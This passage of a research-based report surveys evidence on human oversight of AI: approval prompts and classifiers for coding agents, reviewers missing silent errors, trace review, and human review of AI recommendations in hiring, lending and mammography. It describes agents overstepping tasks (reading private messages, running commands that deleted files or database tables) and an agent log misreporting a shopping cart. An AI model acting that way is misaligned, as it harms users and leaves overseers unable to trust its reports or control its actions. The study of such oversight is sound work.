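Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on).

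#### A nearby experiment with ordinary users

Yan ran an independent experiment on a similar question, though it doesn't replicate Anthropic's. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for instance by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

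Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of this overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Overreach was also common, at seven actions in 18, and participants had just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. People evidently can use a prompt when it states the consequences, though they still let through about two in five unwanted actions.

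For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all the overreach, to the person. This group blocked 53.9%, so cutting prompts from 18 to ten brought no visible improvement. The sessions were too short to show much about fatigue after 50 prompts, but the result suggests that people won't necessarily check more carefully just because they get fewer prompts.

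A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them at the moment of action, and they then approved most of the unwanted actions they saw. They had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

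### What developers do with prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This does not by itself show that they are inattentive, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless.

Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% whose rules covered interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. Sixty-two percent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated check is often no check, so auto mode ignores the very broad allow rules.

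Experience seems to have the same effect. An Anthropic study from February 2026, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

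Live supervision suits some problems better than others. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A developer can fix a wrong approach several minutes in but can't interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second, so live supervision doesn't replace approval for that kind of action.

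Developers' accounts point to the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

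In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who weren't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

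Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Even so, warning developers about approval fatigue seems unlikely to eliminate it.

### The text of a command and its effects

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful command, because its text often doesn't reveal what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the ordinary command `make clean && make`. What "clean" deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the developer sees the same approval prompt whether the command will remove only files that the computer can regenerate or the source code and its entire history.

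To test how much this matters, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and with Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% did. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they did not test the exact product that Anthropic ships, but a different classifier would have lacked the same information.

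The 89% in Anthropic's study is compatible with the poor result here. Anthropic's testers saw commands whose danger was clear from the text, and software is good at recognising those. But neither a classifier nor a person can recognise danger that is contained in a file they haven't opened.

Stricter approval can reduce harm but also block many harmless actions. When the researchers gave their own approving model the whole conversation but no evidence of a command's effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. They then tested each command in an isolated environment and gave the model a short report of which files the command changed and which connections it tried to make. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the model blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

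These tests used automated approvers rather than people, and the researchers were evaluating their own invention partly on tasks they had written. A trial run can't take back an email or a payment, so the researchers disabled network access. A malicious program might also detect the trial and behave well until it is over. But for damage to local files, approvers did clearly better when they were shown what a command did than when they were asked to judge its wording.

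Real cases show the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would allow this. User approval played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports fit both groups). Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever that script contains. One prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed a tangled multi-part script for replacing a single word in a file, and included an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command.

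Public reports overrepresent disasters, so they can't show how often approval prompts fail. They are more useful for showing how bad the damage can be when one does. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data that the user couldn't fully recover, and only 31% were easy to repair.

Zhong and colleagues suggest asking the user fewer questions in advance and making more actions reversible. Their file system holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user has seen which files changed, and prompts the user beforehand only for sensitive access. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. When Wu and colleagues ran the same system on their own hidden-damage tasks and relied on the agent to undo its mistakes, 35.3% still ended in harm. The user's final decision therefore still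 matters, but the user makes it after the work, when there are real changes to review.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The agent presents a plan once, before starting work, and describes its approach in ordinary language. Rejecting it wastes little work, and the developer can explain what to change. An individual prompt usually concerns something routine and stops the work until the developer answers.

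The difference shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch 13 times as much danger, because many developers reject a plan when they simply prefer a different design. Anthropic also planted its dangerous commands in prompts rather than in plans, so the study didn't measure how many harmful plans the testers would have stopped.

Reviewing an agent's plan suits the problems that developers most often step in to correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A reader can often spot a misunderstanding or an oversized change in a plan well before any single command would reveal it.

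A sound plan can still contain a harmful step. In one of the hidden-damage examples, the request was to update a database with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it, and a developer reading "run the database migration" in a plan would very likely have allowed it too. Developers who approve a plan also tend to give up control of its steps, because the standard "yes" option in Claude Code switches the session to auto mode. Plan approval therefore works best when something else keeps the agent to the plan and limits the damage each step can do.

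### Which actions deserve a prompt

Each approval prompt leaves the person answering with less attention for the next. A prompt is justified when the action would be hard to undo or would affect other people, provided the person has information that the software lacks. Examples include deleting data without a backup, changing a live database, publishing a document, spending money and granting administrator rights. In each case, the owner may know whether they intended the action, which is the judgement that Anthropic's classifier most often got wrong.

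Developers' instincts only partly match this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, which is sensible. But 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and reading can also be irreversible. An agent that has read a password can pass it on, and nobody can make the password secret again. Files that contain passwords or keys therefore need a prompt or a deny rule, even though reading them doesn't change them.

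An agent doesn't need to ask before reading ordinary project files, making edits that version control can reverse, or running tests in an isolated environment. Asking about these actions mostly teaches people to click "yes". A deny rule is better than a prompt for actions that no one should ever approve, such as sending a company's passwords to an outside server, because a tired person might click "yes" to a prompt.

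Commands that run hidden code are the hardest to classify. If a command's effects stay on the computer, the harness can run it in an isolated copy and request approval only if the result goes beyond the task. If the effects extend beyond the computer, the developer has to read the script before approving it or restrict what it can access.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes personally, but it also found that people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands. That advice makes sense only if personal review means more than answering an approval prompt. The reviewer should know the system, have time to inspect the script, and see its likely effect described in words they can judge. For example, `make migrate` alone gives an engineer no reason to stop, so the reviewer should also see "Delete three tables from the live customer database, last backed up nine days ago."

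## Checking an AI agent's work after it is done

A person reviewing an agent's finished work can examine the actual result, which an approval prompt usually doesn't show. The reviewer can open the changed files, run the program and spend an hour on it. Software is usually reviewed before the code goes live, so catching a mistake can still prevent harm. But mistakes can be hard to catch because many wrong results look just like correct ones.

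A reviewer normally has the agent's output, any automatic test results, and the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and tool use. All of these can look fine when the work is wrong. A silent error is a mistake that produces no visible sign of failure. The program runs, the tests pass and the agent reports success.

Suppose a gym asks an AI agent for a program that adds up each member's charges, subtracts refunds and ignores cancelled charges. The agent writes one that also ignores refunds. The total is right for every member who never had a refund, so any test without a refund passes. The code is tidy and otherwise does what the gym asked, so a reviewer will probably find the mistake only if they think about refunds.

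### Silent errors in code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this billing task and five others to measure how often people catch silent errors. Each of the 36 participants knew at least basic Python and completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it had an obvious error that failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent error and passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

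Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error, so reviewers' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Most participants did try to check the code:

| Stage of checking | Tasks |
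|---|---|
| The agent's code had a silent error | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant obtained evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Participant recognised the error | 30 |
| Participant fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without testing a specific risk, which makes 28.

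Participants most often fell short by doing checks that weren't relevant to the error. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Neither would necessarily reveal the missing refunds in the billing task. Testing a cancelled charge would show more thought, but the faulty program would pass that test too. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the error but didn't realise what it meant.

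Some errors were much harder to catch than others. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped because the code used `<=` instead of `<`. The 39% is an average over six errors, and a different set could have produced a very different figure.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

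Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, probably because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could easily reward those who miss errors.

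An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants also fixed about 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure, so 12 of 24 is at most a modest improvement. The contrast depends mainly on the 1 in 11, and that result could have occurred because those six people were unusually weak reviewers.

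Feedback seems more promising. Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent errors before this and 18 of 35 afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they found more errors when they did. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

Real reviewers might do better or worse than these participants. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check important work more carefully. But two-thirds of the tasks contained an error, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a developer has when the agent is nearly always right.

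### Reading the trace

A trace shows how the agent reached its result, so it should make errors easier to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues investigated this at Microsoft Research in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The trace listed every step with text and screenshots, but participants found it long and repetitive, and a guess about one ticket price was easy to miss.

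A trace can also be wrong. One participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a written explanation linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review. Participants used each format on different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide.

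When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Often the agent had indeed visited sensible websites in a sensible order. But an agent can follow a good plan and still read the wrong number from a page, and a summary of the plan doesn't show that kind of mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with the full trace. Reviewers could click on a requirement to see the text and screenshots that supported it. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

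| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than with the original one, based on counts of accepted wrong answers calculated from the study's percentages and averages. The small difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the original display.

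With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just passes the usual statistical threshold. But the new display could plausibly create false confidence. The researchers added a green tick by hand beside each requirement that the agent's trace reported as met, so false claims also received ticks. A reviewer could easily mistake a tick for independent confirmation.

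Participants also struggled to judge what the agent had left out. They could check a price against a screenshot, but they could not tell whether the agent had missed a better source. A trace can help if it lists what the agent looked for and did not find.

### Whether reviewers become less careful over time

These experiments were short, but a developer may review an agent's code for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer-term changes in how people reviewed code in public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents during 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

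Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, though 28% of reviewers became less approving, compared with 52% who became more so. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading the code.

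Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people react less to something the more often they encounter it. Another possible explanation is that the code improved. The agents received updates during 2025, and a careful reviewer should approve more and comment less when the code is better. The study didn't directly measure code quality, so it can't rule this out.

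In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient about everything, but better agent code would also explain the difference. Reviewers whose approvals rose also tended to comment less, but that isn't strong evidence of carelessness either, because people write fewer comments when they have fewer objections.

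Approval rose with a reviewer's experience in 65% of the cases that the researchers could model, but with the date in only 46%. If approval rose only because agents improved, the date should matter more than experience. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Teams may also learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, in which case experience would lead to better code as well as more approvals.

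Counting the defects later found in approved code would help show why reviewers commented less. If defects became more common as comments fell, the case for habituation would be much stronger. Otherwise, reviewers may have just stopped spending time on code that didn't need it.

### How developers review in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched their agents live. Many put effort in beforehand by writing instructions, agreeing on a plan with the agent and splitting the job into small pieces, partly because small changes are easier to review. They then examined the finished code, often with one of four shortcuts:

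- They judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library themselves.

The experiments above give reasons to distrust these shortcuts. People accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach looked sensible, and they missed most silent errors in code that had passed its checks. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar material is especially risky because the reviewer is least able to spot mistakes there. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more when they agreed. Comparing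 answers can expose some mistakes, but both agents may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

The developers took shortcuts for practical reasons. The agents wrote a lot of code, and the developers found it slower to read than their own. One spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. Having the agent fix a mistake also creates more work, because it may alter other parts of the program, so the developer has to review everything again.

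Some developers checked the agent's work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes built only for a demonstration. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided nobody later puts the prototype into service without a proper review.

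These developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks leave more to review at the end, which probably makes the shortcuts more tempting.

### Requirements, targeted tests and linked evidence

A reviewer can check work more effectively against a written list of requirements. The person who wants the work should write this list before the agent starts, since they know what the result is for. The agent's assumptions need a separate list, because many of them arise only during the task. In the aquarium example, that list would include the estimated youth price and the assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked seeing assumptions, and some found errors that way. To avoid ticking off requirements that weren't met, someone should check each one against the result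 itself rather than the agent's account of it.

Each important requirement also needs a test that a correct program would pass and a plausible but wrong one would fail. In one task set by Dissanayake and colleagues, the program had to treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same label. A participant noticed that the supplied example never tested this, tried it and found the error. An agent can write such tests, but the reviewer still needs to know which requirements they cover.

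A program can pass its existing tests while doing something its documentation rules out, so those tests may not be enough to check an agent's work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to the code of 100 software projects. Each change contradicted the project's documentation, and they kept only changes that still passed the existing tests. They also wrote a targeted test for each change, which the original code passed and the altered code failed. Because the researchers selected changes that the existing tests missed, the experiment doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

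Sun and colleagues also built an automated check that looks for important choices an agent made without telling the user. It groups each request in the trace with the actions the agent took and the outcome it reported. A language model then reads these groups, identifies choices that the user should confirm, and points to the supporting evidence. The reviewer can go straight to the relevant steps without reading the whole trace.

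The researchers tested three language models on 50 real coding sessions that contained such a choice and 50 that didn't. The table shows each model's results with the raw trace and with the grouped evidence.

| Language model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% to 94% | 88% to 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% to 58% | 40% to 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% to 54% | 36% to 16% |

Grouping the evidence helped all three models, but none was reliable. GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly everything by flagging most sessions, including most of the harmless ones. GLM-5.3 raised far fewer false alarms but missed almost half of the choices that mattered. A reviewer who looked only at the flagged choices would miss whatever the model missed, and the grouped evidence might make them more confident, as the Microsoft display seemed to do. The tests covered only the software, so they don't show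 whether human reviewers catch more errors with its help.

The researchers also added the check to OpenAI's Codex and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without it. In all five, Codex disclosed an important problem only when the check was on. In one task, tests of a connection to an outside service had passed by reusing saved responses, without ever contacting the service. Running each task only once with the check and once without it is too little to show how reliably the check works.

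Another of the five tasks was to find the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of real cases that the classifier finds) mattered more. Without the check, Codex chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%. With the check, Codex asked the user which mattered more, and the user also chose accuracy.

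## Reviewing AI recommendations about people

Hospitals, employers, banks and benefits offices use software that recommends decisions about people, and have an employee confirm or override the recommendations. The reviewer can rarely test a recommendation the way a developer tests a program. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a radiologist who dismisses a shadow on a scan may not learn for two years that it was cancer.

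### When an override helps

A reviewer makes decisions more accurate only if they correct more wrong recommendations than they spoil right ones. Suppose the software makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right in a share *a* of cases. If the reviewer overrides a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones, accuracy changes by:

(1 − a) × c − a × f

Suppose a reviewer overrides half of the software's wrong recommendations and 4% of its right ones. If the software is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 150 mistakes and adds 28. If it is right in 950, the reviewer corrects 25 and adds 38, making the decisions less accurate overall. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but some often do more harm than others. For example, a hospital may willingly accept several unnecessary recalls to find one more cancer.

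*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of evidence on this. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, the gap in performance divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

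| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The relevant comparison depends on the alternative to combining them. If the law requires a person to decide, the combination should be compared with people alone.

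People added most where they were already better than the software. In one set of experiments, AI alone correctly classified 73% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine, people alone 55%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In the same design with photographs of birds, AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people advised by the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore advice about it, which in the formula means a higher *c* and a lower *f*.

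Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

The results varied so much between experiments that the averages can't predict what will happen in a particular hospital or bank. They are also out of date, because AI has improved a great deal since June 2023. On tasks where AI has overtaken people, these results suggest that reviewers will do more harm than good. Confirming or rejecting a recommendation about a person is also a choice between fixed options, the kind of task where people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

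### Hiring and lending

Lawmakers expect human reviewers to stop discrimination as well as improve accuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do stop it, in a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account, and *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) gives a shorter one.

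The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality and was less accurate (84.5% against 91.7% in the lending task). The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

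Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. One group had no software, one had the fair version and one had the generic version. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair and generic versions equally often, and afterwards rated them equally fair. How much they said they had relied on the software was unrelated to how often they followed its recommendations, so an employer can't find out how reviewers use a system just by asking them.

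| Average result | No software | Fair version | Generic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid, participants' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid, software's choices | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums completed, participants' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums completed, software's choices | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without software, participants did no better than they would have by picking applicants at random. Access to the recommendations didn't improve their results, although following them would have. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the researchers didn't test the software on a separate set of applicants.

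The generic version still led participants to choose Italians less often. Without software, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men, but this preference disappeared with the fair version. The shorter paper reports that the generic version led to discrimination against women, while the detailed results in the full report describe less discrimination against men and only a marginal effect of the software's gender grades. The shift against women was clearest among male participants. The nationality result is firmer, and it shows that biased advice can change who gets a job or loan even when reviewers ignore much of it.

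Using the fair software didn't remove the reviewers' own biases either. Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred a nationality or gender chose more applicants from that group, and this effect was about as strong with either version of the software as with no software. German participants were still biased against Italians when they used the fair version.

Participants in the experiment saw only the information the software had already used, so they had no extra knowledge to justify an override. A good reviewer is supposed to contribute that knowledge. A real recruiter, for example, has met the applicant and knows the job, and a loan officer may know why a customer's income dropped last year. In a lending case study, HIIG, a German research institute, argues that human judgement is indispensable for ambiguous applications. That is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for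 sending those applications to a person than for having a person confirm every recommendation.

#### The employer's interests

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Participants saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose perspective to take and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

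Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, and the experiment didn't vary the company's interests. But the experiment's payments created a similar conflict, because the discriminatory software would also have earned participants more. A reviewer whose employer profits from a biased recommendation needs an explicit instruction to reject it. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations and wanted to learn how their decisions turned out.

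### Breast screening

The best example of people and AI working well together is in medicine. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. The software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. The clinic sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one.

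In earlier results from the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. But some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

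*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more and narrowly did so, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

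This success doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone and had no group in which the software decided by itself. The division of work is probably also part of the explanation. The software decided how much human attention each scan received, and at least one radiologist still read every scan.

A clinic elsewhere can't assume the same result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in detection. It also pooled studies of AI working alone and found an average AUC of about 0.89, meaning the software gave a scan with cancer a higher score than one without about 89% of the time. In a new setting, the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

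Radiologists can also override the software when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past scans from 50,000 women at two British centres to test replacing the second radiologist with AI. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They rejected many of the software's false alarms, which made the results more accurate. But they also rejected some of its correct ones, in women whose cancer doctors found only later, between screenings or at the next round. Overall, using AI as the second reader was about as accurate as using two radiologists and took less work.

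Radiologists can limit automation bias by reading a scan before they see the AI's opinion. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without knowing the AI's result. If the software's score was above a set limit, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This preserves two independent opinions, but it saves no reading time and adds discussions.

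### Loss of skill

Reviewers can override a wrong recommendation only if they can still do the task themselves. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for a loss of skill because the evidence that AI helps is strongest there and in breast screening, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The software analyzes the video during the examination and highlights possible growths.

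In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

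This looks like the loss of skill from lack of practice that Bainbridge described, but it happened surprisingly fast, and the study can't establish the cause. It had no comparison group that never used AI, and the patients in the two periods were different. The clinics also did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, up from 795), so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. If the AI was helping, something besides lost skill probably changed.

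The study is still a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly. A hospital could have doctors do some examinations without AI and compare their detection rates over time. If the AI does help, the patients in those examinations miss out on that benefit. Having doctors review old recordings avoids this problem but doesn't exercise the skill of moving the camera and searching for growths.

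### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In the 2021 draft of an article, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed software. An agency can answer any objection to the software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that official. A rule against "solely" automated decisions is especially weak, since an agency may be able to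 satisfy it by adding someone who approves nearly everything.

Green's first claim has held up fairly well in hiring and lending. Heavy workloads make human review worse. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. But breast screening shows that trained reviewers can do well on a narrow task when someone has measured the results, so Green's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of review.

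The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A reviewer may also struggle to prove that they did their job properly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that a court would often need to know the correct, unbiased decision before it could find that software had improperly swayed the reviewer. Views of what counts as fair differ and change over time, so there may be no agreed answer to compare with. According to the analysis, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias for now. So if an employer accuses a reviewer of trusting the software too much, neither side has a good way to settle the matter.

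Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

### Appeal, accountability and layers

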